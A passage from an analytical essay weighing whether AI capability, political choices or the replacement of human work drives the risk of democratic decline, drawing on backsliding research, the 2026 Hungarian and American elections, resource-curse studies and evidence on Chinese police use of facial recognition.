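None of the steps behind the American decline required AI, even if officials used it for some of them. A president issued orders and a friendly Congress let them stand. This is about the most direct evidence there could be for the political view. It also undermines the common assumption that politics changes more slowly than AI, since the legislature of a very old democracy gave up much of its influence within a year.

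Kaufman, citing Levitsky, Way and Daniel Ziblatt, says the United States has moved much closer to competitive authoritarianism. In such a regime, the opposition can still compete in elections and sometimes win, but the government abuses its position so badly that the contest is unfair.

### Decline before modern AI

The number of countries where democracy was declining began rising around the turn of the century. It overtook the number where democracy was improving in 2012 and peaked at 50 in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some police forces had face recognition by then, but no government had software that could read and summarise a nation's correspondence. Leaders in dozens of countries weakened democracy without it, so AI was not necessary for the current wave of decline.

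The count then fell from 50 to 44 while AI improved enormously. This drop doesn't show that AI is harmless. Nord and colleagues point out that some countries, including Russia and Turkey, left the list because their rulers had finished building a stable autocracy. V-Dem also tends to add countries to past years' counts as more data arrive, as it did for 2021. And a ministry that bought an AI system in 2024 may have barely learned to use it by the end of 2025.

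More fundamentally, a cause can matter a great deal even if the harm can occur without it. Secret police opened letters long before computers existed, but computers still made a difference to surveillance. Evidence from before 2022 can fill in only the slow-AI column of the invented table of risks given earlier. It shows that weak safeguards are dangerous without advanced AI, but not whether fast AI would double that danger or leave it unchanged.

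The research on backsliding does offer a clue about where AI would help most. In Kaufman's cases, the hardest thing to secure was usually a majority in parliament. AI might help with that only indirectly, by helping a party win seats or find pressure points on wavering legislators. But censoring the press and harassing civic groups, the two methods that governments use most where democracy is declining, involve a great deal of reading, which AI makes much easier. The imagined prime minister who wants to silence journalists and transfer judges would therefore get more help from AI with the campaign against journalists than with passing the law on transfers.

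### How often countries recover

If political decisions can damage a democracy, they should also be able to repair it. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of the democratic declines in the current wave later reversed. Most of these reversals came near the end of a leader's first electoral cycle, often at an election. The successful cases tended to have working courts and legislatures, a united opposition, independent media and sustained peaceful protest.

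The 70% figure sounds more encouraging than it should, because a country only has to start improving substantially within five years of the end of its decline to count as a reversal. Benin qualifies, though it is still an autocracy. Its president let the opposition back into parliament in 2023 with 24% of the seats. Zambia also qualifies, though its new government has since attacked the press and the country has fallen back below V-Dem's threshold for a democracy.

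Kaufman uses a stricter standard for recovery. Of 13 countries where a leader responsible for backsliding had lost power, only four (Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova) had regained their earlier score for liberal democracy by 2024, and two of those had started from a low level. (His table lists only 12 countries.) The two findings are compatible. Most declines turn around, but few countries return to their earlier level, at least within the first years, and some of Kaufman's 13 had been recovering for only a year or two.

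Poland shows why recovery can stall. The nationalist Law and Justice party governed from 2015 to 2023 with about 51% of the seats in the lower house, enough to pass ordinary laws, and the high court's independence score fell from 3.65 to 0.99. But the party never had the votes to rewrite the constitution, and it later held only a minority in the Senate. In 2023 it lost its lower-house majority to a coalition led by Donald Tusk and gave up power.

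Poland's score for liberal democracy was 0.82 before Law and Justice took office. It had fallen to 0.44 by 2023 but rose to 0.62 in 2024, regaining nearly half of the loss in about a year. After that, the old government's appointees to the Constitutional Tribunal and the body that oversees judicial appointments blocked many of Tusk's attempts to undo earlier changes. In 2025 a candidate backed by Law and Justice narrowly won the presidency, which has the power to veto new laws.

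It is unclear whether AI would have made Poland's recovery easier or harder. A new government can't simply dismiss judges with secure terms, but it could in principle change the instructions of an AI system that its predecessor had installed. An automated agency might then return to neutral work faster than one full of loyalists. This assumes that the old government allowed itself to be voted out, and that the new ministers can get into the system and understand how their predecessors set it up, which isn't guaranteed.

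### Two elections in 2026

Orbán lost Hungary's election in April 2026, even though he had held a two-thirds majority that let him remake the constitution. V-Dem had classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, and its democratic decline was the largest of any country in its group. Five months before the election, Kaufman wrote that Poland's Law and Justice party had failed to make a change of government impossible, "unlike in Hungary".

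The opposition party Tisza, led by the former Orbán supporter Péter Magyar, won 55.3% of the vote in April 2026 and Orbán's party won 36.7%, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a factsheet from the pro-democracy network D-Hub. Turnout was 79%. Electoral rules that favour the largest party had helped Orbán for years, but this time they gave Tisza 141 of 199 seats, more than two-thirds.

D-Hub credits Magyar's win mostly to campaigning on foot. He visited more than 700 towns and villages, and about 2,500 local groups spread his message. Orbán's side used a lot of AI-made propaganda, which D-Hub says failed to persuade. This account comes from sympathetic activists, and nobody knows how Orbán would have done without the AI. But he lost despite sixteen years in power and the AI tools available in 2026.

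Magyar's government took office in May. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, thought that undoing Orbán's damage would be harder than defeating him. Unlike Tusk, Magyar has a constitutional majority, which let him move quickly (OSW, *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, 2026). By September, Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, judged that he was rebuilding democracy with conviction despite some stumbles.

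The same majority worries people who otherwise support Magyar. Hanson's *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?* (2026) reports analysts' warnings of a possible backlash. If one party can replace judges and rewrite the constitution to restore democracy, a later party can do so for other reasons. A country with AI surveillance tools would face the same problem, because a well-meaning government that keeps the tools or builds better ones leaves them to its successors.

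The American midterms followed in November. Staffan Lindberg, who led the democracy report, had called them "a critical test" in the V-Dem Institute's announcement of its findings. There were reasons for concern. The Justice Department had asked nearly every state for its voter lists and sued the 24 that refused. Trump had also ordered, without Congress, that people prove their citizenship before registering to vote, though courts blocked many parts of the order.

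Democrats won both houses by wide margins, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The result means that the administration could not control the outcome, though an opposition victory doesn't prove that an election was fair, as Hungary had just shown. V-Dem has yet to publish its scores for 2026. From January 2027 the new majorities can investigate the executive and withhold money, powers that Congress had largely stopped using. Democrats used their House majority in a similar way after the 2018 elections. Trump still commands the executive branch and can veto laws, so how much the American score recovers will depend on what Congress does and whether he complies.

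AI was far more capable at the time of both elections than when Orbán or Trump first won office, yet voters still removed Orbán and took the legislature away from Trump. This supports the political view at the 2026 level of capability, but it is much weaker evidence about a later level at which AI could do the work of soldiers and officials. Two elections are also a small sample, and neither state had yet handed its police or army over to machines.

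### Why institutions might set the pace

The other half of the case concerns the technology itself. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their use of "normal" covered technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They objected to treating AI as a separate species, a highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent being whose arrival would by itself determine what happened to society.

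A new model doesn't change a ministry's work until someone has built a product around it and the ministry has bought that product, connected it to old records and retrained its staff. Lawyers or a union may also object. If these steps take years, there is time to update the rules that govern the model's use, and whoever writes those rules has real influence over the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the gap between what AI can do and what institutions do with it, and it should hold however good a new model is. Some readers took their essay as a prediction that AI would stop improving. In September 2025, after many people had found OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointing, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who had moved towards their view because of that disappointment had possibly misunderstood it.

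In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, to launch a research organisation called STABL. They sort views of AI by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether obstacles outside the technology will hold back its effects. Many heads of AI companies answer yes to the first and ignore the second. The three argue that some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and concentrate on slowing AI down because they too think capability decides everything. Other people see the obstacles but want to keep existing institutions as they are. The "missing" position is to answer yes to both questions.

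The new statement concedes more to people who worry about speed than the 2025 essay did. The three researchers call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and they plan to test for early signs of it. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and that existing institutions need serious reform, so relying on their natural slowness isn't enough.

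They still make the central claim, citing the 2025 essay, that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect to repeat their tests as models improve, but in the first ones expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If the gap lasts, it will limit what AI can do in politics, where many tasks are open-ended.

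Kapoor and colleagues illustrate their argument with medicine, where AI might discover drugs faster but clinical trials would still take years. The argument is weaker when applied to authoritarian harm. Regulators, doctors and courts slow the use of a new drug because they have the standing to object, but a leader who wants to use AI against opponents can try to remove the people who object. In the United States, more than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025. An agency that has lost its lawyers and watchdogs may adopt new tools very quickly.

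How quickly institutions adopt AI is partly a political choice. This supports the claim that politics drives the risk, but it also makes the prediction that AI's effects will arrive slowly less reassuring. Adoption may be slow in a country where officials can still refuse, but fast in one where the government has already removed those who would, which is also where AI would do the most harm.

### When nobody is left to refuse

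The most serious objection to the political view accepts nearly all of its history but holds that advanced AI might remove a leader's need for human cooperation. Both sides agree that democracies have recovered because people refused to go along with a leader. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to close parliament, but legislators and citizens resisted and the attempt collapsed within hours. American states refused to hand over their voter lists, and a disillusioned supporter of Orbán led the campaign that beat him. In Forethought's scenarios, automated armies and ministries could replace the people a leader now depends on. Past recoveries, which happened when rulers needed human help, would then be a poor guide to the future.

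The reply is strongest for people who carry out orders, such as the soldiers and officials in Forethought's scenarios. It also applies to the clerks who run elections. Nord and colleagues note that 40% of American election officials have left since 2020. A government could fill such posts with software without announcing any change of policy.

Legislators, judges and voters are harder to replace with AI because the law gives them the authority to decide. Software that can draft a perfect judgment still can't legally issue it. A leader who wants a friendlier court usually appoints friendlier judges, which has never required AI. In most of Kaufman's cases, the decisive refusals came from people in these groups, including the Czech deputies who kept their Senate and the judges who upheld the election results in Brazil and the United States.

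But court rulings and election results take effect only if people carry them out. A defeated president leaves office partly because the police and soldiers would not keep him there. If machines that obeyed only the president replaced the police and soldiers, he could ignore both judges and voters. The formal powers that protected Brazil and Poland depend on ordinary officials being willing to follow the law instead of the leader.

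Defenders of the political view can answer that somebody has to put the machines in those posts. A parliament must pay for them, and it can insist on human officers or on systems that obey court orders. This answer works only while people in those posts can still enforce the parliament's decision. Past democracies could resist a bad leader after one took power, often at the next election. A country that automates its police and army has to settle whom they will obey before it knows who will lead it. How much time it has to do so depends partly on the speed of AI progress, but even if progress is slow, the country can lose the protection of human officers as machines replace them one post at a time.

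## The case that replacing human work drives the risk at any speed

On the third view, replacing human workers with machines could strip ordinary people of their influence over the state, even if it took fifty years and nobody wanted a dictatorship. A tax office might replace its clerks with software, an army its drivers and a shop chain its buyers, each for ordinary reasons, and the harm would come from the sum of such decisions. Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in detail. They assume only that machines gradually become a better or cheaper choice than people in almost every role, with no sudden jump in capability, no conspiracy and no rebellion by the AI systems. They think the process could end in human extinction, but people would lose their influence over their governments long before that.

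### Why states need their people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because of deliberate pressure, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because the institutions depend on them. An institution that runs on human work and judgment damages itself if it ruins the people who supply them. The researchers think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

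A state needs its people's taxes, labour and military service. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance pushed rulers towards more responsive institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues build on his work. A government that relies on wage taxes collects more if its citizens are skilled, so it has a reason to fund schools. One that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the people he recruits his police from.

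AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produce most of a country's output, the government can tax the profits and gains little extra revenue from a better-educated population. Automated forces could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders, as in the coup scenarios. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the law, it could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI help of their own. Elections might continue throughout, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

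Governments would adopt AI anyway, because rival states were doing so and because officials are expensive and, unlike software, can take bribes and form factions. If governments later cut back civil liberties, angry citizens would have less power to resist by refusing to work, because the state would depend less on their labor.

### How the losses reinforce each other

Something similar could happen in the economy. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies mostly make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If the workers' share fell towards zero, companies would cater to whoever still had money.

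Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, in which they include beliefs and customs as well as art. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology alive even with few human followers.

Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government that depends on those companies' taxes has less reason to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that the public would simply notice the problem and stop it. People would have to act through a parliament, a labour market and a press that had already lost much of their strength.

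Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. Real societies interpret what is happening to them and fight over it, whereas the people in these scenarios put up little opposition as catastrophe approaches. He expects serious conflict over AI, and thinks the expectation of very advanced systems could set it off before such systems exist. Early conflict would help, because people would be resisting while employers and armies still needed them. The American communities now opposing data centres fit his prediction.

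But prosperity could delay the resistance. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. Workers in that model do well until shortly before they lose their bargaining power. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but he doesn't show that resistance would come early enough or succeed.

### The comparison with oil states

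Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent for the argument about taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) say that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and because they can threaten the powerful, by voting or revolting. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, has much less need for its people's money. Political scientists call the resulting damage to its politics the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to have the same effect on any state, and they call this the intelligence curse.

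Drago and Laine use schools as an example. Even if parents always prefer human teachers, schools won't stay open if the government gains nothing from educated workers and parents have no wages to pay the fees. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because it will keep improving, won't run out, and can replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still has to employ.

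Oil income doesn't determine how a government treats its people, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would last once AI could detect most threats early. Omanis also gained health care but not the power to remove their sultan, so generous payments wouldn't prove that citizens still had influence.

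### What the research on oil finds

Political scientists have argued about the resource curse for more than twenty years. In a review of hundreds of studies, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. Because oil states differ from other countries in many ways that could explain their politics, they followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and some results suggested a benefit.

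Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Most of the two centuries tell us little about it, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person until 1918. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships above and below that $100 level became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those below it became democracies more than twice as often as those above it, and five times as often when the threshold is $500.

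Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and could use the profit to fund patronage and keep taxes low. If this explanation is right, the effect depends on income reaching the government. A country might therefore become a rentier state in this sense if its government taxed AI heavily to support its citizens. It wouldn't if all its AI profits went to foreign companies, though it might lose its wage taxes and become poor.

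The effect also seems to work in reverse. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. That figure overstates the effect of oil, because democracy was spreading anyway for much of the period. Measured against the trend among all 36, the average gain after 15 years was about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Government revenue also fell, by about 10% of GDP within ten years in the countries with data. Andersen, Hamang and Ross are cautious about causation, since something else could have happened around the time of the peak, but the order of events fits the theory.

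None of this settles how new money affects a country that is already democratic, which matters more for the intelligence curse. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) examines a natural experiment in Brazil, comparing about 950 municipalities that receive offshore oil royalties. A fixed formula sets the payments according to location, population and the oil price, so local politicians can't influence them. Windfalls helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where institutions were weak. In those places, incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on administration and their own campaigns. The study shows how politicians use windfalls to gain an advantage within a democracy, but it can't show whether they would go on to end it, because municipal governments have no power to abolish national elections.

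Country-level evidence supports the same conclusion. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, and its state investment fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Timor-Leste had no such history of stable democracy, yet it has remained democratic while depending on oil for most of its revenue.

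Researchers still disagree about how much of the resource-curse argument to believe. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, thought the field was perhaps further from consensus than it had been a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, agree that there is no consensus on the curse as a whole but see substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. The best-supported lesson for AI is therefore that income that doesn't depend on citizens helps existing autocrats stay in power. There is much less support for the claim that it would turn a well-established democracy into an autocracy. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, so we can't learn from their history what happens when a government needs neither its people's taxes nor their work.

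### Liberty as a balance

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, worry mostly about states that become too strong for their citizens. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, add the danger of states that become too weak. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. A state that is too strong suppresses people's freedom, while one that is too weak can't protect their rights or keep order. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, so a free society has to keep adjusting.

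AI could strengthen the state without anyone planning it. In 2022, American regulators made Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. The software had learned this from human drivers, who do it all the time even though it is illegal, and the police usually overlook it. Software makes every violation visible, and Bullock and colleagues worry that a state could detect and punish every minor offence. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them with discretion, and a government that wanted to harass a critic could always find an offence.

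AI could also weaken the state. If citizens and private groups adopted it faster than public agencies, they could use it to hide their finances, invent identities or organise an insurgency, and the government might lose the ability to enforce its laws. This collapse wouldn't be authoritarian in itself, but frightened voters might well turn to a leader who promised to restore order. Two countries that replaced the same amount of human work at the same speed could therefore face opposite problems, depending partly on who adopted AI first.

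### Whether rights came from being useful

Economic usefulness has never been enough to secure rights. Enslaved people were enormously useful to their owners, and Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they won the national vote in 1971. Workers also seem to need the ability to withhold their work collectively. Bullock and colleagues cite research by van Noort, who argued that a larger share of jobs in manufacturing makes democracy more likely because it makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

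AI that replaced workers would take away that ability too, so the argument still holds in this narrower form. But factory jobs have been a shrinking share of employment in rich countries for decades, and most of those countries are still democracies. Either other kinds of work give people similar leverage, or democratic institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. The second possibility would be very good news, but nobody has tested it against the loss of nearly all jobs.

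Dictators also have to satisfy party officials, generals and business owners, and AI could change who these people are. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research on repression, Kaire (2026) said that new sources of wealth can let a leader bring in new allies and weaken established elites. He pointed to China, where Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees AI and the state promotes companies that follow Xi's priorities. A ruler who does this still depends on other people, but on fewer of them, and they owe their success to him.

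Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the argument. They no longer work, so they can't strike, yet few politicians in a democracy dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote in large numbers and younger voters expect to retire too. This shows that the vote, which is Drago and Laine's second reason for governments to care, can protect people who have no economic leverage of their own.

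The example of pensioners doesn't show that the vote would be enough to protect people if almost everyone were in the same position. Pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who keep the state running and who would object if the government cancelled an election. The closest existing case may be a rich oil monarchy, where citizens can live well on state money but can't vote out their rulers. Those countries were not democracies before the money came, so they are a poor guide to what would happen in a democracy.

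### Taxing AI income while people still have the vote

If voters still have power today, they could use it to claim a share of the income from AI before they lose their jobs. The invented figures below describe a country that taxes all income at 30%, before and after AI triples its economy and takes over most of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
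| Profits and other income | 40 | 285 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

Take-home pay falls from 42 to 10.5. Without raising the tax rate, the government could make up the difference with payments of 31.5 and still have 58.5 left, nearly twice its old budget. If AI makes a country this much richer, it can easily afford to support people who have lost their jobs.

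The political problem remains, because people would now get three-quarters of that income from the government, which would get only a twentieth of its revenue from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution only moves the problem, because people who have lost their influence over the economy come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. They recommend taxing AI revenue, but mainly as a stopgap.

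Some ways of distributing the money could reduce this danger. Brazil's incumbents gained their advantage from spending they could direct, such as public jobs. An equal payment to every adult, fixed by law, gives a politician much less to trade for votes. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies directly, so that a government would have to confiscate property to punish them. But both protections need courts that can enforce them against the government. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid growth. England's landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost ground to entrepreneurs.

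Competition between countries is another obstacle. Drago and Laine fear that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income would fall behind its rivals. The example suggests that an ordinary tax rate might be enough, but profits are easier to move abroad than wages, and a country with no AI companies may have little to tax. Voters in the United States could probably secure a share of AI income without other countries' help, but voters in a small country that imports its AI might need an international agreement.

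### The role of speed and political choice

This view treats the extent of replacement as the main cause, but speed and political choices also affect the result. Norway was fortunate to have reliable courts and honest officials before it had oil. A democracy facing AI would likewise need rules on ownership, payments and oversight in place before people lost their leverage, and faster progress leaves less time to establish them. Slow replacement has its own danger, because if one occupation disappears every few years, a majority may never object, while millions of sudden job losses might lead one to.

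Political choices also affect how far AI replaces human work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own, though they expect companies and states to evade rules that cost them money. The pressure to replace people also varies by institution. A country that insists on human soldiers may lose a war to one that doesn't, but courts and election offices have no foreign rivals in the same sense. A parliament could keep people in those posts for the price of their salaries, even while machines took over most other work.

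## Whether AI makes repression work

If the risk depends mainly on how good AI is and how fast it improves, better AI should make repression more effective wherever police use it. If it depends mainly on politics, the same system should produce very different results under different governments. China is the best place to start testing these predictions because its police bought facial recognition early and on a huge scale, through public contracts that researchers can read.

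### What Chinese police bought after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest in China with records of government contracts. The unrest records come from a global database that uses software to extract events from news reports. They list 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The contract records cover about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. The economists matched these with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one contract from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

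They then tracked China's prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), its security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so police seem to have bought AI in response to it.

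Something else could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A local building boom, for example, might bring angry workers and bigger police budgets. The researchers therefore looked at unrest that the weather helped to cause, since a thunderstorm can affect whether people gather but has no obvious link to a police contract signed months later. They used 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, to predict where unrest would break out on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Purchases rose even more after this unrest, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

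Police forces also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after a department bought AI, it was hiring fewer officers, and more of its new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This gives the replacement view some early support, because facial recognition was already doing part of the work of officers who could have refused an order. But the departments still needed people to interpret the results.

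### Whether the AI reduced unrest

Beraja and colleagues measured how strongly unrest in each prefecture responded to the kind of weather that usually brings it. Directly comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less police AI would be misleading, because police buy AI where there is already trouble. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less.

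AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, had no clear effect of this kind, so the result is less likely to merely reflect modern, well-run local governments. Cameras alone didn't reduce the response to the weather either, but a larger combined stock of cameras and AI cut it by more than half. The software seems to have mattered, which favours the view that capability makes a difference.

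The evidence is still weaker than a headline figure of one quarter suggests. Two of the four versions of that estimate narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The weather is close to random, but police choose how much AI to buy, and a chief who buys a lot may also recruit more informants or threaten more families, which could also explain the result. The researchers could check only some of these possibilities, and found that neither police hiring nor local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result.

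The study is better evidence that AI reduced surges of unrest linked to the weather than that it reduced unrest overall. In average weather, prefectures with the larger stock of AI had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is almost nothing. Because the study compares prefectures with one another, it also can't detect a nationwide effect, such as people everywhere becoming more cautious. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

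All of this concerns face-matching software from the 2010s, which couldn't read a long conversation or work out why two people had met. The study compared places that had bought more or less of roughly the same technology, so it measured the effect of adopting the technology, not of improving it. For the speed view, it shows that fairly limited AI already had a measurable political effect, but it can't show how much that effect grows as AI improves.

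The study also found an effect in the opposite direction. Two years after winning their first police contract, companies that won it following a period of high unrest had released about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%, some of them for commercial customers. They were also about three times as likely to begin exporting. Here, a political decision to watch the public raised AI capability, so treating technology and politics as separate causes would miss part of what happened.

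### Why protest counts can mislead

Many people doubt that surveillance works, because protests in China have continued. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded dissent has kept rising as China's digital controls have grown. They call the evidence ambiguous and accept that surveillance may have prevented some protests, but they find the gap between the technology's promise and its results hard to ignore.

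Their figures come from the China Dissent Monitor, a project of the American organisation Freedom House. *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 11* reports 5,343 events for 2025, up 44% from 3,704 in 2024. The table starts with the third quarter of that year, from *China Dissent Monitor 2025 Issue 10*. The 2026 figures come from *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from a Taiwanese news report, *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026).

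| Quarter | Events | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

(The last change implies a slightly higher figure for 2025 than the first row does, presumably because the monitor adds events that it finds later.)

Neither the rise in Freedom House's count of protests in China in 2025 nor the fall in 2026 shows whether surveillance works, because Freedom House can count only the protests it can find. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half, and thinks the campaign explains much of the drop in its count. Even before the campaign, two-thirds of the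 2,970 Douyin posts about protests that it checked from the second half of 2025 had disappeared. Freedom House says some posts last only minutes, so its staff have to record them quickly.

Suppose 4,000 protests take place in each of two quarters. If 35% leave a trace online in the first quarter, the monitor counts 1,400. If censors reduce that share to 21% in the second, it counts 840. AI can cause this drop in the count without deterring anyone, because platforms use it to find and delete posts.

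Even with a perfect count of protests, we would not know how many would have happened without surveillance. Suppose an economic slump would have doubled a country's protests without AI, but with AI they rose by only 44%. Surveillance would then have prevented more than a quarter of the protests that would otherwise have happened. China's economy did give people more to protest about. In the four months before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Freedom House recorded 60% more protests over unpaid wages than a year earlier. The weather study partly addresses this problem by comparing how places with different amounts of AI responded to similar conditions.

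The total also treats very different protests alike. Workers led 44% of the events in the third quarter of 2026, homeowners 27% and rural residents 9%. Most protesters wanted their wages, lower fees or compensation for land. The Communist Party may be able to tolerate thousands of such disputes if its surveillance stops anyone from joining them into a national movement. A better test would track how often protests spread between cities, how long they last, and what happens to their organisers afterwards.

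Some protests have no organisers for an AI system to find in advance. In June 2026, residents of Chongqing gathered outside the home of a man who had abused and killed cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day, which brought out more people, and the protest lasted four days before a crackdown ended it. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to a person or an animal brought hundreds of people onto the streets. No AI system could have identified the people in these crowds a month earlier from their political records, though cameras may well have helped police identify them afterwards.

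### The arithmetic of false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, offer a more basic reason to doubt that AI can find a regime's opponents. A prediction system gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a person becomes a suspect. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more harmless people, who may turn against the government as a result, while a high one misses some opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and they think it is worst when opponents are rare.

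An invented example shows why. Police monitor ten million people, of whom 1,000 are organising against the government. Their system flags 90% of the organisers. The columns differ only in the false-alarm rate, the share of non-organisers the system flags.

| | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Others flagged | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
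| Organisers as a share of people flagged | 0.9% | 47% |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 100 |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the system would flag 111 harmless people for every organiser. Police could ignore most of the alerts, which would make the system pointless, or pursue them all and anger about 100,000 people who had done nothing.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's health code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status on their phones during the Covid pandemic. A red code could confine people to their homes, sometimes because of a mistake they had no practical way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against the lockdowns spread across the country that November, and in December the government abruptly dropped most of its controls.

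This is good evidence that rigid, unexplained controls create anger. It is weaker evidence about false alarms in the search for dissidents, because the code was built to find infections and the bank customers' red codes were deliberate. The lockdowns were also damaging the economy, which gave the government another reason to end them. The government didn't lose control, since it went on to detain some of the protesters.

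### How better AI could weaken the argument

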